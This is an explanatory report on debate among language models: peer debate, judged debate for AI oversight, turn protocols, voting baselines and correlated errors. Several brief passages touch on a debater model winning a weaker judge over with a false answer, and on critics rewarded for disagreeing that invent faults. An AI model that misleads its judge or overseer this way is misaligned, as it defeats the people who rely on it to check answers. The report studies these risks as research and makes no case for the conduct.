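# Debate, critique and reconciliation among language models: turn structure, withheld information and unstable outcomes

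## Background: two reasons to make language models argue

In a debate among language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), several instances of a model exchange arguments about a question before the group, or a judge, settles on an answer. Researchers build these exchanges for two reasons, which Qian (2026) compares in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* With *peer debate*, they hope to get a better answer than one participant would have given alone. The participants share a goal, and they answer, read one another's reasons and revise. *Judged debate* is meant to help a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, assess answers the judge could not have checked unaided. Here the participants have opposed goals, and each tries to win the judge over.

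Evidence about one reason often doesn't apply to the other. If cooperating models reach the right answer together, that is no evidence that a judge would catch a model trained to win with a false answer.

### Agents, rounds and transcripts

An *agent* is one instance of a language model with its own prompt (the text it receives as input) and its own view of the conversation. Three agents may be copies of the same model that differ only in the text they receive and in the random sampling of their outputs. A *model call* is one request to a model and the message it returns. A *round* is a pass in which every agent produces a message, and the *transcript* is the accumulated record of those messages. In most designs, agents see one another's messages because a controlling program pastes some or all of the transcript into each agent's next prompt. Papers differ in whether the opening answers count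 as a round. This report counts them as one, unless it is giving a paper's own count.

Identical copies of a language model can disagree because the model's output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this choice, so that at zero the software should always pick the most likely token, and above zero it can pick others. Even at zero, commercial services do not reliably produce the same output twice, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely token early in a calculation can change the rest. A wrong answer may therefore be a chance result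 in one sample or a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

### Peer debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave peer debate its standard form and illustrates it with a school maths problem. The agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up the algebra incorrectly and answers 225. Another works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gives the correct answer, 595. The program then shows each agent the answers and asks for an update. The first agent now uses the figure of 140 rubies but repeats part of its mistake about the emeralds and answers 560. After one more exchange, it corrects that mistake and both agents answer 595.

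A *flip* is a change in an agent's answer from one round to the next. The first agent flipped twice, from one wrong answer to another and then to the right one.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, write the procedure down compactly. There are $N$ agents and a question $x$. In round 1, agent $i$ draws an answer $y_{i,1}$ from the model's distribution of answers to $x$. In every later round $t$ it produces

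$$y_{i,t} = D(x, R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the set of all the agents' answers from round $t-1$, its own included, and $D$ is the model with a prompt asking it to revise. After $T$ rounds, the most frequent answer among the $N$ final ones wins. Setting $T = 1$ leaves a plain vote among independent answers, which will matter shortly.

In one of the founding papers, Du and colleagues found that three GPT-3.5 agents solved 85% of a hundred grade-school maths problems with two rounds of debate, compared with 77% for one agent and 81% for a majority vote. They also reported gains in arithmetic, chess and the accuracy of short biographies, but acknowledged that the agents sometimes converged on a wrong answer with full confidence.

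Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used debate for a different reason. A model that reviews its own work tends to stick with its first answer even when that answer is wrong, so they had one agent disagree with another and a third decide when to stop and which answer to keep. They tested this on 200 puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another of three times its radius, where the tempting answer is three but the correct one is four. GPT-3.5 scored 26% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37% with this kind of debate, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 51% alone. With the same method, GPT-3.5 also matched or beat GPT-4 at translating Chinese sentences whose literal reading goes against common sense.

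This setup belongs with peer debate because of its purpose, although it has assigned sides and a judge, as judged debate does. The debaters' prompt includes the words "our objective is to find the correct answer", and no debater gains by winning with a false answer.

Many studies of peer debate have followed. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 primary studies, finds that most use much the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages word for word and a vote decides the outcome. The survey attributes this to convention, since few researchers have systematically compared the alternatives.

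### Judged debate

Judged debate is older, and it began as a proposal for AI safety. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, but that stops working once the answers are too hard for people to rate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other before a human judge, where one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on their central claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported this claim with a formal game and an analogy with complexity theory, but said that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

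In their one experiment, two agents argued over which digit a picture showed by revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge was a weak image classifier, not a human, and no language models were involved. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The researchers left debate in ordinary language to future work because the dialogue systems of 2018 were not capable enough.

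In judged debate, accuracy means how often the *judge* reaches the right verdict. The natural comparison is with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant had to argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. The consultant had double the usual length limit so that the judge got as much to read as in a debate.

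Assigning the answer this way sets a low bar for debate. A judge who simply trusts the consultant will be right half the time, and a model made to defend an answer it would never have given may be an unusually poor advocate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the agent produces its own answer and defends it. A gain over open consultancy is better evidence that opposition itself helps, so it is worth checking which kind of consultancy a study used when it reports that debate did better.

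### Comparing peer debate with a vote

For peer debate, accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's final answer is right. If an exchange turns a share $a$ of the answers from wrong to right and a share $b$ from right to wrong, accuracy changes by $a - b$. The two shares are worth reporting separately, because a change of zero may mean that nothing changed or that the agents corrected ten wrong answers and replaced ten right ones with wrong ones. Changes from right to wrong are fairly common even when a model reviews only its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-3.5 to review and revise its answers to a set of commonsense questions. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

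A debate uses many more model calls than a single answer, so it isn't necessarily worthwhile even if helpful flips outnumber harmful ones. A much simpler way to use those calls is to ask the same question several times, independently, and take the most frequent answer. This is the *majority vote baseline*, which papers usually call self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). That paper showed that the method improves considerably on a single line of reasoning.

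The voting baseline gets more accurate with more samples. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples, a majority vote among three samples is right about 65% of the time, and a vote among nine about 73%. Voting lowers accuracy if the model is right in fewer than half of its samples. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that average accuracy rose on all three models tested as the vote went from three samples to six to nine.

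A debate should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute. A debate of $N$ agents over $T$ rounds makes $N \times T$ calls, so the fair baseline is a vote among $N \times T$ independent samples. For three agents over four rounds, that means twelve samples. Comparing the debate with only three samples, one per agent, would attribute to the debate any improvement that nine more independent samples would have produced without it.

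That is roughly what happened with the first maths result. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote over three samples, but the debate used more than three calls. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same version of GPT-3.5 and the same prompts, on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the grade-school collection from which the original hundred came.

| Calls per problem | Peer debate | Majority vote |
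|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 76.7% (single answer) |
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate narrowly beat the three-sample vote. When both methods used the same number of model calls, debate lost to voting, and it lost by more at nine calls than at six because the second exchange added nothing while the extra samples kept improving the vote.

Other early audits were nearly as discouraging. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested several published methods with GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, three of them medical. No method was best on every dataset, and debate did not reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of pooling samples. Debate was also unusually sensitive to its settings. The method of Liang and colleagues did worst on a set of US medical licensing questions, but it did best after Smit and colleagues added an instruction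 to agree with the other agent 90% of the time. On the counter-intuitive puzzles, disagreement helped instead. Debate may therefore work well when tuned, but the right settings depend on the kind of question, and finding them requires questions with known answers.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran a broader comparison of five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They limited each method to about six calls. When the prompt for a single answer asked the model to think step by step, none of the five methods beat that answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Without that request, debate with GPT-4o-mini beat the single answer in 34 of 45 comparisons. Much of debate's early reputation seems to have come from comparisons with weak baselines.

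Comparing methods by number of calls slightly favors debate, because agents must reread the transcript in every round, which takes extra computation. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, measured this across 23 openly available models. They chose small models because the strongest make too few errors on such benchmarks for debate to fix. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on academic exam questions and 5.7 on commonsense questions, and debate corrected more answers than it made wrong. Nine independent samples matched the debates on the first two and beat them by 2.3 points on the third. The debates processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the nine samples and took 1.6 times as long.

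The same study found an error that had lowered debate's score. Long transcripts were silently overflowing the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it. The same error may affect some older negative results.

At least one careful comparison favours debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) matched methods by estimated running time, which covers both the arithmetic and the moving of the model's weights in memory. With Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the best debate set-up reached 70.0% and the best majority vote 68.7%, a gap of 13 questions. Both winners were chosen on those same questions, which tends to favour the method with more settings to try, and here that was debate. The result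 is still a counterexample to the idea that debate is never worth the extra computation. The winning set-up used four agents and two rounds. Using more than four agents lowered accuracy on that exam, and adding rounds lowered it with two agents and otherwise made no difference.

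## Turn structure: who speaks, who sees what, and who may answer

Two debates with the same number of agents and rounds can work very differently. Every agent might commit to an answer before reading anyone else's, or only the first speaker might. A debate's *protocol* is the set of rules, fixed in advance, that determines whether agents write at the same time or in turn, which messages each one sees, whether agents choose their own sides, whether a challenged agent may reply, how many rounds there are and what ends the exchange.

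*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* identified 151 designs. Agents write simultaneously in 47% of them and one after another in 42%, and most of the rest mix the two.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

The standard form of peer debate, which Du and colleagues introduced, is *all-to-all revision*. The agents all write at once, and each sees the previous round but nothing from the current one. Versions differ in how much of its own history each agent sees. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent keeps its full history but sees only the latest message from each of the others.

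In a *sequential round-robin*, agents speak in a fixed order and each reads everything written so far. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, use three agents and four rounds, which makes twelve messages, and take a vote on the answers from the last round. Only the first message is independent, because the second agent has read one answer before it gives its own, and the third has read two.

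Simultaneous turns keep the agents' first answers independent, and a vote is not worth much without that independence. Sequential turns lose it but let each agent react to the newest message. Agents who write at the same time can talk past each other, and two may even swap answers, each persuaded by the other's previous answer.

The two protocols make the same number of calls but differ in waiting time and prompt length. With three agents and four rounds, simultaneous calls can run in parallel, so the program waits four times, while the round-robin has to wait twelve times. Round-robin prompts include 66 earlier messages in total, counting a message each time it appears in a prompt, compared with 27 for all-to-all revision if agents see only the previous round.

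*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses agents to grade other models' answers. The agents speak either in turn or simultaneously, and in a third version an extra model summarises each round for all of them. Simultaneous turns were introduced to remove the influence of speaking order, which is measured in a later section.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) varied the protocol while holding models and prompts fixed. Three open models, the largest with about 21 billion parameters, forecast inflation in light of 20 world events. Agents that could see messages from the current round referred to one another slightly more often than agents that saw only the previous round, but the difference could be due to chance. Forecasts converged most when a judge model ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one for the next round. The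 study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that silencing an agent improves forecasts.

Some designs instead use the prompt to tell agents to reason independently. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) instructs each agent to work through the key steps again before reading its peers' answers. But those answers appear above the instruction in the same prompt, and a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. The instruction may still help, but only withholding those answers guarantees independence.

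### Limiting what agents see

When every agent reads every other agent's messages, the number of messages the program must paste into prompts grows with the square of the number of agents. One remedy is to drop older messages. In *L-MAD* (2026), which tests debate on legal reasoning, agents see only the two most recent turns. This keeps prompts short, but an objection can drop out of them before any agent has answered it. Summaries also save space, but they may leave out an important detail.

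A full transcript can also repeat a mistake. If three agents give the same wrong answer and a fourth gives the right one, the wrong answer appears three times. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore filters messages between rounds. An additional model call takes all the answers and the latest vote, and picks the agents whose answers differ most from one another and from the majority. The program passes on only those agents' messages, word for word, or everyone's if the filter picks nobody.

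The filter returns only the agents' identifying numbers, so it can't distort what they wrote. When the filter had to return the messages themselves, the smallest model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 74.7% to 57.0%.

The savings were modest. In tests on two tasks with two of the models, the filter kept an average of 2.7 to 3.8 messages out of four, and 5.5 to 6.1 out of eight. The filter's extra call made debates about 9% slower. Across six benchmarks and four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat a majority vote by about one to six points on average. However, the vote used only four answers, while the debate could use up to twelve calls plus the filter's.

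It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from preserving disagreement. On arithmetic with a 3-billion-parameter model, standard debate scored 46.3%, the full method scored 79.7%, and a version that kept the most *similar* answers scored 73.0%. So most of the improvement in that test must have come from something else, perhaps the other information the method adds to the prompt, such as the result of the last vote.

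### A leader with supporters

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cuts communication further by putting one agent in charge of the answer. This leader answers alone, and the program estimates its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. If the leader seems confident, the exchange ends. Otherwise another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader still seems unsure, a third agent offers support and the leader revises again. An optional appeal to an "expert" agent can follow. The helpers never debate among themselves, so adding more to the pool doesn't lengthen any agent's prompt.

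With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition maths problems, this design scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven samples scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a three-agent debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. The design beat the vote by four problems, so the saving in tokens is the more convincing result.

The design is weak when the leader is confident but wrong, because no other model gets to challenge it. When Yoa and colleagues pooled results from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, about one in seven of the highest-confidence answers was wrong.

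### What counts as a critique

In an invented example, an agent must work out how many people can sit in a hall with 14 rows of 12 seats if a quarter of the seats are broken. The right answer is 126, since 42 of the 168 seats are broken. The agent miscalculates 14 × 12 as 148, subtracts a quarter, and answers 111.

A *critique* is a message that identifies a particular step or claim in another agent's answer and gives a reason to think it is false, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose an agent calculates 14 × 12 as 148 and reaches a final answer of 111. "14 × 12 is 168, not 148" is a critique. "I get 126" is a rival answer, even if it comes with full working, because it conflicts with 111 without locating the mistake. "111 is wrong" is a vote against the answer. "How did you get 148?" is a request for clarification, which may expose the error but makes no claim that could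 itself be wrong.

A critique is useful in practice because a reader can check it without solving the whole problem. Here, the check takes one multiplication. Given a rival answer instead, the reader would have to compare two solutions and find where they differ.

Some protocols build in these distinctions. In *HEDGE* (2026), agents choose among seven kinds of move, and refuting and questioning are separate moves. A refutation opens a side discussion to settle the conflict, which uses one of at most 15 rounds. The prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* tells agents to consider an objection only if it names a specific step where a number, formula or factual claim is wrong. That rule would allow the critique of 148 but exclude the bare vote against 111.

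In ordinary all-to-all revision, agents mostly receive rival answers, and no agent has the job of explaining another's mistake. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, add a step before each revision in which every agent writes a separate message to every other agent about the recipient's reasoning. The sender can support, rebut or refine that reasoning, or ask a question, and the recipient decides what to do with the message.

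With four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and five rounds, the extra step raised the accuracy of the final vote from 29.6% to 34.8% on problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, a gain of about five problems in 90. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.7%. But the four agents write twelve of these messages before each revision, which adds 48 messages to a debate that otherwise has 20. Bao and colleagues report that comparisons that control for the number of calls also support the method.

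### Assigned sides, chosen sides and the critic's incentives

In an *assigned-side debate*, the program assigns each agent an answer to defend. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) prompts the first speaker to "zealously support" its side. The second speaker reads that opening, rebuts it and adds arguments of its own. When there is a judge, it reads both sides and decides.

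Assigning sides guarantees that both answers get a defender, even if the two agents would have picked the same one. It can also make the agents disagree when there is no real doubt about the answer, and one of them may have to argue for something false. Some designs in the survey swap the sides between rounds so that a stronger debater doesn't help the same side throughout.

In the *proposer and critic* protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the proposer produces its own solution, the critic reads it and decides whether to agree, and a judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. Neither agent has to defend an answer it would reject. But if the critic makes the same mistake as the proposer, it will agree, and the judge will receive no objection.

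A critic that is free to agree gives the judge two kinds of evidence, its argument and the fact that it chose to object. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones. If the judge starts with even odds and learns only that this critic objected, the judge should put the chance that the solution is wrong at 80%. If the critic is rewarded only for disagreeing, it will object to everything, so the judge learns nothing from the objection itself and must rely on the argument alone.

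Rewarding a critic for disagreeing encourages it to search hard for faults, but also to invent them. A critic that is free to agree may approve a solution it hardly checked. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, both agents can win, so an agent doesn't lose by agreeing with a good solution.

Cooperating agents can face a similar requirement, even with no reward for winning. In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), every agent must criticise every other agent's answer, even if it is correct, before any agent revises.

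### The right of reply

Critics make mistakes too, so many protocols let the challenged agent respond. In *proposer, critic and rebuttal*, the proposer answers the critique before the judge rules. *ARGORA* (2026) attaches each rebuttal to the critique it answers, so unanswered objections are easy to see.

Allowing a reply lets whoever writes last make a claim that nobody can challenge. Giving the critic another turn just hands the critic that advantage. Elasky and colleagues have both agents write at the same time, so that neither gets the last word. After the critic has taken its position, each agent writes a speech, reads the other's and writes a second. Claims in the second speeches still go unanswered.

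The basic version with a critic needs three calls, one each for the solution, the critique and the ruling. A single rebuttal adds a fourth call and gives the judge more to read. The later section on critics covers whether a rebuttal is worth the extra call.

### When the exchange stops

The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds, which makes the amount of computation predictable. Xu and colleagues chose four because accuracy and agreement had largely levelled off by then in a pilot. The drawback is that easy questions get as many rounds as hard ones.

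Stopping a debate when the agents agree saves rounds, but the rule needs an exact definition of agreement. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two agents look for errors in clinical notes. If both think a note is wrong, they count as agreeing only when they identify the same wrong term and propose the same correction. A looser rule would count them as agreeing even if they had found different errors. If they disagree, they debate for a second round. A judge reads the transcript afterwards in either case. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a statistical test to decide when to stop, with a limit of eight rounds.

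A rule based on agreement cannot establish whether the agents' shared answer is true, and some agents agree very readily. Du and colleagues found that debates lasted longer and ended in better answers when the prompt presented the other agents' answers as "additional advice" than when it asked for an update based on the others' opinions.

### One question through three protocols

The table below applies three protocols to the question about the hall, using hypothetical exchanges rather than experimental results. Agent A always makes the planted error, 14 × 12 = 148, and the last column describes one plausible course of events.

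| Protocol and call | What the agent sees besides the question | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| **All-to-all revision** | | |
| 1–3: A, B and C answer | Nothing | A gives 111; B and C give 126 |
| 4–6: A, B and C revise | All three first answers, with working | A changes to 126; B and C keep 126 |
| **Sequential round-robin** | | |
| 1: A answers | Nothing | 111 |
| 2: B answers | A's answer | 126, or 111 if B trusts A's multiplication |
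| 3: C answers | A's and B's answers | 126 or 111 |
| 4–6: A, B and C speak again | Everything written so far | Each keeps or changes its answer |
| **Proposer, critic and rebuttal** | | |
| 1: A proposes | Nothing | 111 |
| 2: The critic responds | A's solution | 14 × 12 is 168, not 148 |
| 3: A replies | Its solution and the critique | A concedes, or defends 148 |
| 4: The judge rules | The solution, critique and reply | 111 is incorrect |

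In all-to-all revision, two of the three agents have already reached the correct answer, 126, before any agent sees Agent A's error. Agent A has to find its own mistake by comparing the solutions. It might instead switch to 126 only because the other two agents gave that answer, and the transcript could look the same in both cases.

In the round-robin, B sees the error before doing any work of its own. If B accepts 148, C reads two answers of 111 that both come from the same multiplication.

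With a critic, A learns exactly which step is in dispute. If the critic had wrongly claimed that 14 × 12 is 158, A could have pointed that out in its reply. This protocol uses two fewer calls than the others, but it ends with a ruling that 111 is wrong, without requiring any model to produce the correct answer, 126.

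## Correlated errors and what an exchange can add to a vote

The majority vote baseline improves on a single sample for a reason the French mathematician Condorcet set out in 1785. If three voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and with enough such voters it is almost certain to be right.

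Condorcet's result assumes that voters err independently. Suppose a model gets the same 60% of questions right every time and the other 40% wrong. It is as accurate as one of Condorcet's voters, but its samples will always agree, whether there are three or three hundred, so voting gains nothing. A panel of different models has the same problem if the models all fail on the same questions.

Voting is good at correcting errors that agents make independently but bad at correcting errors they share. The best reason to add a debate is that it might correct some of the shared errors.

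### How many votes a panel is worth

Let $r$ be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if one voter's mistake carries no information about whether the other is wrong too, and 1 if they are always wrong together. A formula from survey sampling, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, converts $n$ correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

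Seven judges with $r = 0.5$ count as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is two here.

The formula assumes that the voters are about equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. It also measures how much the average vote fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. Suppose seven voters are each right 60% of the time. On half the questions they all copy a single answer, and on the other half they vote independently, which makes $r$ equal to 0.5. Their majority is right 65.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for seven independent voters. This is slightly better than three independent voters would do, although the formula gives an effective number of only 1.75. The effective number is therefore useful as a warning about a panel, but it doesn't predict the panel's accuracy well.

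### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared errors across more than 350 models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it looks only at the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right.

On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company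 and architecture. So as models improve, a panel makes fewer mistakes, but a vote becomes less likely to correct the ones that remain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the label most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

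The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual tendencies but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

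The ambiguity of some items, which makes a human majority a debatable standard of truth, explains little of the result. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the better judges barely helped. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and its independent counterpart.

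Evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed accounted for their shared errors. Mixing families can reduce the correlation, but none of these panels was close to independent.

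A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they still beat every individual judge. In other cases the best single model is more accurate than the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model alone on 90.5%. Relying on the best model, however, requires knowing in advance which one it is.

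In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the right answer was present but lost the vote. An exchange could, in principle, do better on those questions. Luck accounts for some of them, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so an agent with the right answer may face a large and united majority.

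### One model in three roles

A simple way to seek variety is to give copies of one model different instructions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested this with three agents running GPT-5.5 Chat. All three read the same claim and evidence and judged whether the evidence supported the claim. One acted as a skeptic looking for gaps, another as an advocate willing to accept paraphrase and direct inference, and the third as a domain expert checking names, quantities and coverage. Each gave an independent verdict, read the others' arguments and then gave a final verdict. Fixed rules combined the final verdicts.

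Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single agent's to 4.4 points below it. The single agent was GPT-5 mini, so these differences mix the effects of debate and of using a different model. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel scored slightly below a single agent that used a reasoning model instead of GPT-5 mini.

Within the panel, the advocate and the domain expert made largely the same errors, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 depending on the benchmark. The skeptic's errors were nearly identical to the advocate's on one benchmark (0.98) but much more distinct on another (0.29). Pooled over all six benchmarks, the correlations for the three pairs average 0.67, so by Kish's formula the three agents are worth about 1.3 independent votes. When the skeptic gave a different answer, the other two could still outvote it.

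The second round also added little that was new. Ji compared the arguments using text embeddings and found that second-round arguments were typically close to something from the first round. The exchange seems mostly to have made the agents accept claims with less support. That helps on a benchmark where a model rejects too many good claims and hurts on one where it already accepts too many bad ones.

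One comparison in the study does favour the exchange. On a benchmark of claims from Wikipedia, agents scored 83.6% when they could see the previous round's messages and 78.8% when they couldn't. The model was the same in both cases, so this is better evidence about the effect of reading earlier messages than the comparison with GPT-5 mini.

Ji also tried to fix the panel by rewriting its prompts automatically. On 120 fresh items, the best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, a gain of seven items, all of which the original panel had abstained on. But the panel failed on 49 of the 120 items with the original prompts and with all seven rewrites. The rewrites changed how often the panel committed to a verdict, but they didn't give it a new way to work out whether a claim was supported.

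### A proof that debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain conditions peer debate doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right. Their proof describes an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The counts define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from that distribution and then draws an answer from those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, each answer's chance is its share of the counts, so an agent with counts of (3, 2), where the right answer comes first, is right with probability 3/5.

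Debate changes this belief only by adding to the counts. When an agent reads its peers' messages, it adds one to the matching count for each answer, regardless of the reasons behind the answer or which agent gave it.

The remaining condition is that the agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model meet this condition if they start with the same counts and all read one another.

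Suppose an agent with counts of (3, 2) reads two peers, each right with probability 0.6. On average the peers add 1.2 to the count for the right answer, and they always add two to the total. The agent's expected belief in the right answer after the exchange is

$$\frac{3 + 1.2}{5 + 2} = 0.6,$$

exactly what it was before. In any one debate the belief will move. It rises to 5/7 if both peers are right, and falls to 4/7 if one is and to 3/7 if neither is. Weighted by their chances of 36%, 48% and 16%, these outcomes average 0.6. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.

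If the peers were each right with probability 0.8, the expected belief would rise to 4.6/7, or about 0.66. If they were right only half the time, it would fall to about 0.57. Counting peers' answers moves an agent's expected belief towards its peers' accuracy, so a weak agent gains from stronger peers and a strong agent loses from weaker ones. When the agents are identical, the expected belief doesn't change.

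A vote taken after the debate may even be slightly worse than one taken before it. Suppose three agents with counts of (3, 2) each add all three first answers to their counts, including their own, as in the model of Choi and colleagues. Each agent is still right 60% of the time. But because they all added the same answers, their new answers are correlated, and the accuracy of a vote falls from 64.8% before the debate to 64.2% after it.

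Choi and colleagues tested the theory on debates among five agents across seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote averaged 72.4%, the best form of debate 69.9% and a single agent 62.0%. Debate averaged less than the vote with both models despite using at least ten extra calls per question. Debate did better than the vote on some tasks. On commonsense questions, for example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.7% after two rounds of revision and 83.0% with the vote. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, debate and voting were almost level on both benchmarks tested.

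The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theory predicts, but Qwen's result on arithmetic doesn't fit well. A vote on the first answers scored 99%, and a vote after five rounds of revision scored 67%. Correlation alone can't explain a fall that large. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and if five agents still averaged 81% after debate, a vote among them would score at least 68%, however correlated their errors were. Debate probably made the agents themselves slightly worse on this task.

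To find out how much better debate could be, Choi and colleagues tested a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. After five rounds of revision, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic questions from 50.0% to 68.3%. They also tested two more realistic versions that used the majority answer in place of the right one. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in the other, they switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds of revision, both versions averaged about 76.3% accuracy, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than a plain majority vote.

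The theorem holds for agents that update by counting. How well it applies to real models depends on how closely they resemble such agents, and researchers have challenged each part of that description.

### Confidence and more varied first answers

Counting each answer once ignores how confident the agent was. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more likely to be right and agents give them more weight. In the example above, suppose a right answer adds 1.5 to its count, because the agents giving it tend to be more confident, and a wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief then rises from 60% to 62.7% after one exchange.

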